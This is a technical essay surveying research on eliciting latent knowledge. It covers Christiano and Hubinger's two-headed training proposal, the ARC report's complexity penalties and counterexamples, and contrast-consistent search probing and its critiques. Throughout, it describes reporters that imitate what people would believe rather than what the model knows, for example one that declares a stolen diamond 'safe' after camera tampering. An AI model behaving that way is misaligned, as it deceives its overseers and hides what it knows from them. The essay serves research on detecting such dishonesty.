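Christiano had noticed a version of this problem and suggested a remedy, which Hubinger quotes and develops. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which computes how a small change to each parameter would affect the penalty, then adjusts all the parameters to reduce it. If the penalty comes from a disagreement between the heads, training can reduce it either by improving the human model until the predicted answer matches the honest one, or by simplifying the modelled world until the honest answer is easy to match.

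A *stop gradient* blocks the second way. It makes the algorithm treat a chosen quantity as a constant when calculating the adjustments. Christiano would apply it to the honest head, so that training adjusts the human's answer to fit the honest one and not the other way round.

Christiano was still uneasy about the stop gradient. The algorithm looked much more likely to work with it, but became harder to reason about as a whole. The bit counts all describe systems drawn at random, which involves no gradient to stop, and he was "very scared" that he could find no equivalent for that case.

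Hubinger's version of Christiano's method has an honest head, an imitating head and a *guard*, which checks whether a human would understand the question and determines whether the other two heads have to agree. It uses an old version of the second-stage parameters wherever Christiano would put a stop gradient, and a new version everywhere else. The honest answer therefore comes from the old version, and a new human model has to match it. Changing the human model so that nobody in it lives for a million years gives no advantage in this comparison, because the target stays the same.

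Hubinger calculated that this gives the correct human model a factor-of-two advantage over the altered one. If the factor applies to the length of the avoidance rule, a 100-bit rule would have to remove more than 200 bits of behaviour to be worthwhile, where 101 used to be enough. That would stop the marginal cases, but not the million-year example above, in which 100 bits remove 5,000. Hubinger suspected that repeating the procedure could make the factor arbitrarily large, but he had not done the analysis.

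The procedure is also hard to carry out. One step is to draw parameters uniformly, so that simple and complicated human models are equally likely. Choosing a neural network's weights uniformly doesn't achieve this, because many more settings of the weights produce simple behaviour than complicated behaviour. Hubinger thinks this step is probably impossible for neural networks. He hopes that an ordinary stop gradient would have the same effect, but says he has no strong justification for this.

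A comment on Hubinger's post offers some encouragement from image recognition, where a method called BYOL trains networks without labels. The network has to give matching outputs for related images, which it could do perfectly by giving the same output for every image. Other methods prevent this by including pairs of images whose outputs must differ. BYOL instead trains the network to predict the output of an older version of itself. The commenter explains that if the first version gives varied outputs, its successors must do so too in order to predict it. So a fixed target can keep a network away from a trivial solution in practice, although BYOL doesn't involve deciding which questions a human should understand.

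The stop gradient gives the same factor of two against the human model with a switch. It does not help with the basic form of rocks for brains, since a guard that never requires agreement leaves the heads with nothing to match. Running Hubinger's construction on a dataset instead of all inputs avoids rocks for brains but makes the prior depend on the data again.

### Basic facts

Hubinger suggests making the understandability check much less ambitious. It would only have to pick out a reasonably large set of questions that people should always get right, rather than everything a human should understand. Requiring agreement only on questions about "basic" facts would probably be enough. The definition of a basic fact would have to be short and could not refer to the human model. Hubinger writes that this "doesn't actually seem that difficult".

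Such a check would rule out the empty human. If "Will Alice take the train home?" counts as basic, the human must answer it whatever the second stage has drawn, so a human who says nothing fails. The human model with a switch would have to include basic knowledge of rivers and metals, though it could still leave out everything more advanced. The check would not prevent event avoidance.

Finding the definition looks harder than Hubinger suggests, because the questions also have to be varied. "All sums of two whole numbers" takes very few bits to state and covers infinitely many questions, but a human model needs only addition and the meanings of the number words to pass. That might save a few hundred bits, far short of 10,000.

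An explicit list of questions would provide the variety, but it would be far too long. At 50 bits per question, the 10,000 questions that Christiano's example needs would take 500,000 bits. The developers could write the list themselves and require agreement only on those questions, so that the list would add no bits to the system. But then the prior would depend on a dataset again, and an imitating model could exploit that.

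A short rule might be able to reuse what the first stage already contains, including the honest head's vocabulary and a model of the physical world. For example, it could call a question basic if it asks whether some ordinary object, bigger than a shoe and smaller than a house, is in plain view. That covers thousands of nouns, and the rule might well fit into a few hundred bits. If the check took 300 bits and the saving were the full 10,000, the honest model would need N + 1,300 bits, only 300 more than the imitating model. Christiano's careful labels could make up the difference.

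But people don't always get such questions right. A cardboard train might look real from the platform, or the observer might be asleep or looking the other way. In each case the correct human model gives a wrong answer or none, and the prior rejects it after a single failure. It would be hard to dismiss these cases as too rare to matter, because the proposal relies on an adversary that searches for inputs on which the condition fails.

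Adding a requirement that the observer be awake and paying attention makes the rule depend on the human model again, and a model in which everybody is always asleep would pass. Perhaps a definition could avoid this, for instance by covering only facts that don't depend on the situation, such as whether ice is colder than steam. People could still be asleep when asked, so the developers would also have to specify an ideal answerer, which takes additional bits. The idea may still be workable, but defining "basic" now seems to pose the same difficulty as defining "should understand".

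Nobody seems to have published a definition of basic facts that meets these requirements. By January 2023, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues were working out, in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, how to use predictive models safely "in the absence of a solution" to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Hubinger later co-authored *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), which tested methods on existing language models that state things they believe to be false. The best methods involved fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception and prompts that encourage honesty. Neither requires a definition of what a human should understand.

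## Complexity penalties on a system that reports what another model knows

In the two-headed proposal, a single system learns to predict the world and to answer questions about it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) separates the two tasks. One model learns to predict, and another then learns to report what the first one knows. When training the reporting model, developers can add a penalty that should be larger for a dishonest reporter than for an honest one. The paper considers five such penalties and, for each, describes a case in which it could fail.

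### The predictor and the reporter

The diamond on its pedestal comes from their main example, in which an AI system guards a vault. The *predictor* receives the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, such as closing a door, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people. But if a thief puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, the video can look the same as if the diamond were safe.

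To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the screen somehow. The *reporter* reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers train the reporter only on scenes that people can judge with confidence.

An honest reporter translates the predictor's variables into human terms. An imitating reporter takes only the predicted video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. (Christiano and colleagues call these the "direct translator" and the "human simulator".)

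In Christiano's earlier bit counts, the imitating model was short because it reused the human model inside the world model. Stopping the reporter from reusing the predictor's human model would not be enough, because the reporter could contain its own. Christiano and colleagues treat this as the harder case and look for penalties that cover it.

Better labels only force the reporter to imitate a better-informed person, as with the careful investigators in the Alice example. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover, and the vault's operator exploits one of them. An observer who checks three others will miss the attack, so the operator's labels are more accurate. But a reporter can match those labels by checking all 100 weaknesses for the observer. It would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows, even if the predictor had learned that physics.

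### Translating between mismatched world models

An honest reporter needs a rule for turning the predictor's picture of the world into a human one. Christiano had written about this problem before, and called the rule c. In outline,

honest answer = Answer(question, c(what the predictor infers))

imitating answer = Answer(question, what a person would infer from the predicted video)

Here "Answer" turns a human picture of the world into words.

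Sometimes c is easy to write down. For example, the predictor might have a variable for every point in space that records what is there, while a person only distinguishes between the diamond being "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". The reporter can go through the points until it finds the diamond, then check which of the person's categories that location falls into.

In other cases it is unclear what c should report. Suppose the predictor models individual bacteria, but the human model only has "sick" and "not sick". If Alice has a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that will not make her ill, c can only report "sick" or "not sick", and either report leaves something out.

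The human concept may also be mistaken. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air. If ten guests caught flu at a party, the researchers would like the reporter to say that miasma was present, because the word refers to whatever actually causes such outbreaks. If somebody poisoned the guests, the reporter should say there was no miasma, even though people would still infer that there was. The researchers say they have no general definition of the right translation, or even an argument that one must exist.

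They therefore test their penalties only on questions with plain answers. A reporter's answer counts as a failure only if it is unambiguously wrong and the model both understands the question and knows that the answer is wrong. A question about whether a diamond is missing qualifies, but one about miasma is too vague. They have no formal definition of "know" either, but think their cases are clear enough without one.

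Even where c is well defined, it may be long. The imitating reporter doesn't need c, only a model of how people picture the world and what they would expect to see on camera. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* states that all the counterexamples depend on this kind of mismatch.

Christiano did not think his two-headed proposal would solve the problem. An honest model could use agreement to shorten its human model, but it would still have to specify c. An imitating model could shorten its description of how people picture the world by requiring that picture to fit the predictor's. He thought the imitating model could easily be shorter, because people may themselves learn by looking for simple models that predict well.

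### The reporter's length

Each penalty enters training in the same way. Developers look for the reporter that minimises

errors in its answers + λ × penalty

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Christiano and colleagues assume that the labels contain no mistakes, so an honest and an imitating reporter both make zero errors. Training should then find whichever has the lower penalty.

The most obvious penalty is on description length. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" measures this in its sketch of the algorithm by the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters. There was some reason to expect this penalty to favor an honest reporter, because it only has to specify which of the predictor's variables correspond to "diamond" or "robber", while a reporter that imitates people has to contain everything they believe about how diamonds and robbers behave.

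The penalty fails if the predictor's model is much more detailed than the human's. Christiano and colleagues show this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. All other cells are dead at the next step.

Suppose the people who live in this world cannot see single cells, only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block. They have learned to recognise five kinds of object from changes in these counts, and they call them A to E. An E, for example, moves in a straight line at speed two. The predictor applies the true rules to individual cells. The question is whether there is an E at a certain place and time.

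1. The honest reporter looks up the pattern of cells that makes up an E. It then adds up the probabilities of all the histories in the predictor's model in which that pattern is at that place and time.
2. The imitating reporter reads off only the counts that the predictor expects. It works out which histories of objects a person would consider compatible with them, and reports how probable an E is among those.
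3. On the training questions, the counts leave no doubt and people are right, so the reporters give the same answers.
4. The honest reporter has to store the pattern for each kind of object, and the patterns grow with the number of cells. The imitating reporter stores how objects behave, and "moves in a straight line at speed two" takes about as many bits for a large object as for a small one.

The table gives illustrative lengths for five square patterns at one bit per cell, with a guess at the length of the human model.

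| Size of each object | Honest reporter | Imitating reporter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 cells | 500 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 100 × 100 cells | 50,000 bits | 3,000 bits |
| 1,000 × 1,000 cells | 5,000,000 bits | 4,000 bits |

The penalty selects the honest reporter when objects are small and the imitating reporter when they are large. The imitating reporter would wrongly report an E if someone arranged other cells to produce the same counts as one, while the honest reporter would find no E there.

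Christiano and colleagues also consider training a reporter that answers only one kind of question, such as where the Es are. An honest reporter would then need one pattern instead of five, while an imitating one would still need most of the human model. But even one pattern of a million cells is far longer than 4,000 bits.

The example assumes that large patterns cannot be compressed. A pattern with a lot of repetition could take far fewer bits, so the honest reporter might get the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues would still reject the penalty, because they reject any method that fails in one plausible case. But because the example depends on an assumption about compression, it is weak evidence of how often the penalty would fail in practice.

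### The reporter's computation time

A penalty on computation time should favour an honest reporter, because the predictor has already computed what happened and the reporter only has to look up the result. A reporter that imitates a human has to start from the video and infer what a human would conclude, even to answer one simple question.

The size of the predictor can cancel this advantage too. If the predictor has 10^13 variables, an honest reporter may have to look at a great many of them to answer almost any question. In the Game of Life, the honest reporter has to compare up to a million cells with its stored pattern. Christiano and colleagues assume that the people's observations get coarser as the objects get larger, so the imitating reporter's work grows more slowly.

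Imitating human reasoning is easy for a reporter only if the reasoning itself is easy. Some reasoning is practically impossible, such as working out an encrypted message from its coded version. Developers could try to fill the training data with questions that are very hard to answer from the video but easy if you know what happened. Encryption itself probably won't work, because both reporters might fail on it. Nobody has shown that suitable questions exist, but Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about this counterexample than about the earlier ones.

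A partial success might also be enough. If the fastest reporter contained an honest translation alongside some misleading shortcuts, developers might be able to extract the translation and discard the rest.

### Reading the predictor before it reaches the video

The predictor computes the video last. It might first work out that a robber takes the diamond at minute 10, and only later that the screen he put up tears at minute 50 and reveals the theft. Once the predictor has reached minute 10, an honest reporter can say that the diamond is gone, but an imitating reporter has to wait until the end, because what people believe depends on whether they see the tear.

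One possible penalty counts how much of the predictor's computation the reporter relies on, plus the reporter's own computation. Without the second part, the reporter could avoid the first by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing all of the predictor's computation itself.

Unfortunately, we can sometimes tell what people will believe before we can tell what is true. Suppose the robber hacks the camera at minute 5 so that it will always show the diamond. Whether he can take the diamond depends on a lock he won't reach until minute 10. At minute 5, we can't yet tell whether he will take it, but we can be certain that people will believe it is safe.

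A reporter could output "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think it is. In training, what people think is always true, so this shortcut never causes an error and sometimes saves computation, which gives the reporter a lower penalty than an honest one. When the robber hacks the camera, the reporter outputs "safe" at minute 5 and never detects the theft.

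In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center held a contest for new ideas and received 197 proposals. Several involved other restrictions on what the reporter can read. One would let it see only a small, fixed part of the predictor, but a predictor might store its conclusions as a list in the order it reaches them, so the answer would have no fixed location. Another would show different reporters random parts of the predictor, hoping that some parts would contain enough information for honesty but not for imitation. This fails if imitation needs much less information than honesty, because nearly every part that is enough for an honest reporter is then also enough for an imitating one.

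A more promising idea was to compress the predictor's state so that it no longer revealed the video but could still be used to answer many questions. The most compact version may contain only the conclusions that a person would draw, including the mistaken ones. A system might not be able to compute this version in reasonable time, so the proposal at least makes imitating a person harder.

### Working with many different predictors

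An honest reporter is specific to one predictor. For example, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would give nonsense for a predictor that used those variables for something else. An imitating reporter works with almost any predictor because it needs only the video. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest a penalty equal to the logarithm of the number of predictors with which the reporter gives plausible answers.

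This penalty is based on the two-headed proposal and uses a very similar algorithm. An honest reporter offsets its length by narrowing down the possible predictors, just as an honest head in the earlier proposal offsets its length by narrowing down the possible human models.

The bit count is similar too. Suppose a predictor takes P bits, so that there are about 2^P possible predictors of that length, and a reporter takes R bits. If the reporter works with only a fraction 2^(−s) of those predictors, the combined penalty for its length and for the number of predictors is

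R + P − s

Suppose the honest reporter takes 10,000 bits, the imitating one takes 1,000, and the predictor alone takes a million. If using the honest reporter lets the predictor be 9,500 bits shorter, the two together take 1,000,500 bits. The imitating reporter barely shortens the predictor, so its total is about 1,001,000 bits, and a penalty on total length favours the honest reporter.

An imitating reporter can also make itself incompatible with all but one predictor. It stores a copy of that predictor, makes a few random checks against the copy before each answer, and outputs nonsense if anything differs. This saves all P bits, but the stored copy takes P bits, so the total is still 1,001,000, too high to beat the honest reporter.

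The result changes if the predictor is simple. No reporter can save more than P bits, so the honest reporter's total cannot fall below its own length of 10,000 bits. With a 2,000-bit predictor, the imitating reporter's total is 3,000 bits. A predictor can be simple yet enormous, as in the Game of Life, where the same few rules apply to every cell.

A real predictor would also have to know the world's initial state, including what people are like, which takes more than 2,000 bits to describe. Christiano and colleagues reply that this probably doesn't help, because an imitating reporter also contains a detailed model of people and saves just as many bits on that part of the predictor. They do not consider the question completely settled.

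Two contest entries tried to strengthen the penalty by also applying it to reporters that developers could easily modify to work with many predictors. The Alignment Research Center answered that a reporter's program could be scrambled so thoroughly that modifying it would be as hard as building an imitating reporter from scratch. If imitation is much simpler than honest translation, a scrambled imitating reporter could still be simpler than an honest one.

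#### Filling in part of the reporter

Christiano and colleagues also adapt the two-headed proposal to shorten the reporter instead of the predictor. Training would specify only part of the reporter, and a search would fill in the rest so that the reporter's answers fit what people already know.

Suppose the predictor represents the world in terms of quarks. The specified part might describe a diamond only as some rare arrangement of quarks that is hard, sparkles and occurs in the Earth's mantle. The search then finds an arrangement that fits. A few facts may be enough to identify diamonds, so this could take fewer bits than specifying either the full arrangement or everything people believe about diamonds.

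However, "whatever people would take for a diamond" also fits these facts. The specified part must exclude such solutions, and it is not clear that any short description does. The penalties on length, computation time and reliance on the video involve no such search, since they only compare finished reporters.

### Inconsistent answers

The remaining penalty compares a reporter's answers across many situations. An imitating reporter handles each video separately, so its answers might make no sense when people look at them together.

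Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless something stops him. The vault system normally has a 1% chance of defending the diamond and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond looks safe. Some action sequences also repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this corrupts the camera and raises the chance of tampering to 49%. People notice the repeated access but think it is insignificant, so they still put the chance of tampering at 1%.

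With these sequences, the diamond looks safe in about half the videos. A person who sees one of those videos would think a successful defence and tampering equally likely. Over many videos, the imitating reporter therefore reports tampering in about 25% of cases, a defence in another 25%, and both in less than 1%. If the two events were unrelated, they would coincide in about 6% of cases. The honest reporter reports tampering in 49% of cases, a defence in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, as expected for unrelated events. A penalty for reporting the two events together less often than expected by chance would favour the honest reporter.

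But a more elaborate imitating reporter could look for such patterns in its own answers and adjust those answers. To know which way to adjust them, it must find where people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the enormous predictor many times. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a model of intermediate size might be enough. If that model were twice the size of the human model, and the predictor were 10^12 times the size of the human model, the reporter could run the intermediate model many times and still use far less computation than an honest translation.

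They call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might still give honesty a large advantage. However, they suspect that a false but consistent set of answers always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth.

### Using the penalties anyway

None of the penalties held up, but Christiano and colleagues would still use several of them if they had to handle a powerful system at short notice. They would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties and reject a plan if any reporter mentioned tampering. A reporter that imitates people is unlikely to raise an alarm that people would not, so even one warning deserves attention. The method stops working if training rewards reporters for being alarming or for disagreeing with each other. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps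 50%.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, ran an experiment that bears on reading a predictor early. They trained 96 language models, using eight base models and 12 sets of questions, to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In one task, the models judged sums and learned to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high when the prompt contained "Bob".

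The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict Alice's answers from the model's internal activations. The model's output matches the right answer in Alice's case, so a probe could have learned to detect either. On Bob's prompts, probes on the middle layers usually gave the right answer even though the model's output was wrong. Probes on later layers were less predictable, so the researchers chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best layer's probe on prompts like those it was trained on.

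This rule resembles the penalty on reading the predictor late, although Mallen and colleagues chose it by observing which layers worked. With it, the best type of probe trained only on Alice's easy questions recovered 75% of the performance gap between Bob's and Alice's answers on hard questions. That is encouraging, but the models may have been an easy case, since a simple linear probe could find the right answers in them, whereas the counterexamples concern predictors whose honest translation is very long. The experiment also doesn't test the penalties on length, computation time or the number of compatible predictors.

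*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a different approach. It keeps the distinction between an honest and an imitating reporter, but trains a language model to answer under evaluation standards of varying reliability. When developers use the model, they ask it to answer under the standard of an ideal evaluator. To do this, the model would have to extrapolate beyond the evaluators it has seen, but it could instead imitate the best of them.

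*MechELK* (2026) intervenes in the model's activations directly. The method finds a direction v that seems to represent knowledge and adds it to the activations h at one layer:

new h = h + λv

The number λ controls the strength of the intervention. If the intervention is too weak, the hidden knowledge may not show up in the answer, and if it is too strong, it disrupts the model's other behaviour. Developers choose λ by trying values on a small set of questions for which they already know what the model knows, so this step still needs labels.

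## Searching a model's activations for consistent answers

Developers usually train probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on statements whose truth they already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to train one without labels. If a model represents whether statements are true, something in its activations should take opposite values for a statement and its negation. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), searches the activations for a pattern with this property. It doesn't use the model's output, so it might still work when the model repeats a human mistake.

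### From a question to a probability

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of these statements is true and the other false, but the method receives no information about which is which.
2. Run both statements through the model and record its activations at the last word, which form a long list of numbers. The model itself doesn't change.
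3. Normalise the activations. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and the average of all the "No" statements from each "No" statement.
4. Train a probe that turns the activations φ into a probability that the statement is true:

   p = σ(θ·φ + b)

Here θ is a list of weights, b is a single number, and the function σ maps any score to a number between 0 and 1.
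5. To answer a question, average the probability that its "Yes" statement is true and the probability that its "No" statement is false. If the average is above 0.5, the answer is "yes".

Without the normalisation, a probe could answer "yes" to everything by giving 1 to every statement ending in "Yes" and 0 to every statement ending in "No". After step 3, θ·φ averages zero in each group, so the scores average b in both and can't all be positive in one group and negative in the other.

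### The two loss terms

Let p⁺ be the probe's output for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ its output for the "No" statement. Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all questions:

consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The confidence loss is zero when the probe assigns a probability of zero to at least one of the statements.

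| Probe's output | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rejects both statements | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fairly sure of "yes" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Certain of "yes" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement is perfectly consistent but doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones. The confidence loss rules this out, but on its own it would allow another degenerate solution, in which the probe rejects every statement.

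Neither term determines which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better accuracy, so their evaluation used labels for this one choice. They also describe a way to make the choice without labels, in principle. If two statements land on opposite sides, one of them is false, so the statement that both are true is also false. The side where the probe puts this combined statement is therefore the "false" side.

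### What it achieved in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS with six language models on ten datasets, including film reviews, topic classification and questions about a text. They left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, after an adjustment that made each answer equally common, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1 for direct questions.

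Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result is weak evidence that UnifiedQA retained knowledge while giving false answers, because most of the other models resisted the prefix and a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. The prefix may simply have confused UnifiedQA. They did not test any model that was actively lying.

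A much simpler method did nearly as well, with an average accuracy of 70.1%. It takes the difference between the two normalised activations for each question and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most. It then answers each question according to the sign of its difference along that direction. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is often a *salient feature*, a property of the inputs that a model represents strongly. But a salient feature may have nothing to do with truth.

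### Any property will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of a question can perfectly satisfy the consistency conditions set by Burns and colleagues. The probe only has to output 1 for the "Yes" statement if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and the opposite for the "No" statement. Burns and colleagues had expected few features other than truth to satisfy the conditions.

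Suppose the property is that the question begins with the word "Is".

| Question | Right answer | Begins with "Is" | p⁺ | p⁻ | Probe's answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is ice colder than steam? | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Do cats have kidneys? | Yes | No | 0 | 1 | No | 0 |
| Is seven an even number? | No | Yes | 1 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Do fish have feathers? | No | No | 0 | 1 | No | 0 |

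In every row the two probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so both loss terms are zero. The probe gets two of the four questions right, which is no better than guessing. A probe that got all four right would also have a loss of zero. There are 2^4 = 16 ways to answer four yes-or-no questions, and for each one there is a probe with a loss of zero.

The general proof is just as short. If h is 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, then p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, so

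consistency loss = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues prove a second theorem for imperfect ones. Suppose a probe outputs p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 for the two versions of a question, which means "yes". Subtracting both numbers from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which means "no". The consistency loss is 0.01 either way. The original confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01, but only because it rewards outputs near 0 and not outputs near 1. They correct this by squaring the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.01 in both cases. With the correction, reversing a probe's answer to any question leaves its loss unchanged. So for any probe and any other set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss.

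The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that they can be written in a form as simple as the CCS probe, or that training would find them. The probe that training finds depends on the model, the prompt and the training algorithm. The loss gives no reason to expect this probe to be the one that tracks truth, so experiments are needed to test whether it is.

### Banana or shed

Farquhar and colleagues tested label-free methods on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and on two versions of the smaller model T5. In most experiments, they compared what the methods found in an ordinary set of prompts and in a modified set. They trained CCS 50 times on each set from different random starting points. They also ran PCA and k-means, which sorts the activations into two clusters.

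The first experiment used two statements about each film review, one that it was positive and one that it was negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of both statements for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half. With ordinary prompts, all the label-free methods classified the reviews well from Chinchilla's activations, but with the extra words their accuracy fell to 50%. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the reviews by the added word, and a substantial number of the 50 CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. Probes trained with labels still worked well.

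Both statements about a review end with the same added word, so a probe that only detected "Banana" would give them the same output and fail CCS's consistency condition. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that CCS can still find the word if the probe uses a combination of features. The probe outputs a high number for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and a low number for the other two pairings. The two statements then get opposite outputs, and the probe's answer is "positive" whenever the word is "Banana". Normalisation removes the average difference between "positive" and "negative", but not this combination if the model represents it separately.

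The added words did not always mislead these methods. On a dataset of topics, PCA and k-means still found the right answers in Chinchilla. The version of T5 trained to follow instructions was also more resistant.

### What Alice thinks

Real datasets don't contain such obvious distractions, so the next experiment used an opinion as the distraction. The prompt introduced a fictional expert, again called Alice, whose answers everyone copies. After each review, it added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The statement to be judged was "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". The label-free methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With the instruction-trained T5, this happened only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

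Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may be checking whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word after "I think it is", rather than tracking Alice's beliefs. Exactly one of the two statements has a match, so this check would give the same answers as tracking her beliefs.

Another experiment avoided the problem by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. The task was to choose the topic of a text from two options. The prompt began with examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. In Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right topic.

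This result has a different weakness. The statements had the form "Alice says 'Choice 1'", so they were about what Alice says rather than which option was the correct topic. Alice never names a company when she can avoid it, so when the correct topic is a company, the true statement is the one with the wrong topic. The probes whose answers matched Alice's may therefore have been tracking whether each statement was true.

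Farquhar and colleagues also changed the instructions without adding a distraction. They gave Chinchilla questions that invite common misconceptions, and in some prompts told it to read each question literally and avoid popular myths. These instructions made the label-free methods more accurate, especially PCA and k-means. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects knowledge should not depend on such instructions. But Burns and colleagues had already said that CCS works only if the model actively evaluates whether the statement is true, and the instructions may have made it do so.

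### Checking a probe with a planted feature

Farquhar and colleagues offer their modified prompts as sanity checks for future methods. A tester adds a feature unrelated to the right answer, then measures how often the method's answers match the feature and how often they match the truth. The tester can do the same with a character's opinion, or reword the instructions to see whether the answers change. Comparisons with a random probe and simple methods such as PCA show how much the new method contributes.

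Part of this check works without an answer key. Suppose a probe's answers match the added word 95% of the time. The word was chosen at random, so it matches the right answer about half the time. The probe's answers differ from the word on only 5% of the questions, so its accuracy on these prompts can't be much above 55%.

Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because testers can only add features they have thought of. A dataset might contain a pattern that nobody has noticed, such as a link between the first word of a question and its subject.

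Farquhar and colleagues also compared the answers of CCS and PCA. The two methods agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracy would. Since PCA seems to ignore logical consistency, they took this as evidence that the consistency condition does little. But PCA on these differences doesn't ignore it. In 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, pointed to a standard identity:

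variance(A − B) = variance(A) + variance(B) − 2 × covariance(A, B)

If A is the score of the "Yes" statement and B the score of the "No" statement, the variance of A − B is larger when one score rises as the other falls. PCA finds the direction with the largest variance, so it also favors opposite answers to opposite statements. The agreement between the methods suggests that the special loss in CCS adds little to PCA, but it doesn't show that consistency plays no part.

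### Characters have consistent beliefs too

Researchers could add more consistency conditions, such as requiring a probe to give the same answer to a rephrased question. Farquhar and colleagues expect that better methods could avoid crude distractions such as "Banana", but they doubt that such methods could separate a model's knowledge from the beliefs of a character it simulates.

Someone who thinks the Earth is flat will accept the statement that it is flat, reject the statement that it is round, and judge paraphrases of each the same way. A probe that tracked this person's beliefs would therefore pass the same consistency tests as one that tracked the facts. Representing such beliefs would help a language model predict its training text, which was written by people with many cultures, political views and superstitions. This is the problem of the reporter that simulates a human, except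 that the model may simulate many people.

To get around this, Collin Burns had suggested that if only a few features in a model behave like truth, researchers could list them all and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues reply that models can represent a great many features, and that other people's beliefs are likely to be among them. Neither side had counted the features that behave like truth. Farquhar and colleagues present their wider claim as a hypothesis, and their experiments with Alice support it only weakly because there are other explanations for what the probes found. Their logical point is stronger, since no consistency condition can exclude a character whose beliefs meet it. The model's own knowledge might still differ from its simulations in some other way, but a method would have to look for that difference specifically.

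### Repairs

Some researchers extended CCS. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), for example, starts from the same two loss terms and adds measures of how robust a model's latent knowledge is. Others tried to fix the method or find out why it works.

#### Normalising each cluster separately

To remove distracting features before training the probe, Laurito and colleagues average the activations of each question's two statements and cluster these averages. They then normalise the "Yes" and "No" statements separately within each cluster. If all the questions in a cluster end in "Banana", the combination of "positive" with "Banana" amounts to just "positive", and subtracting the averages during normalisation removes it.

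They repeated the experiments with film reviews on Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. The table shows the accuracy on reviews with distractions.

| Distraction | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |

This is a large improvement, but it depends on the clusters being unrelated to the right answers. If every question in a cluster had the answer "yes", all its "Yes" statements would be true and all its "No" statements false, so subtracting the averages would also remove the information about truth. Laurito and colleagues say that in practice the averaged activations seem to carry no information about knowledge, but that this may need more study.

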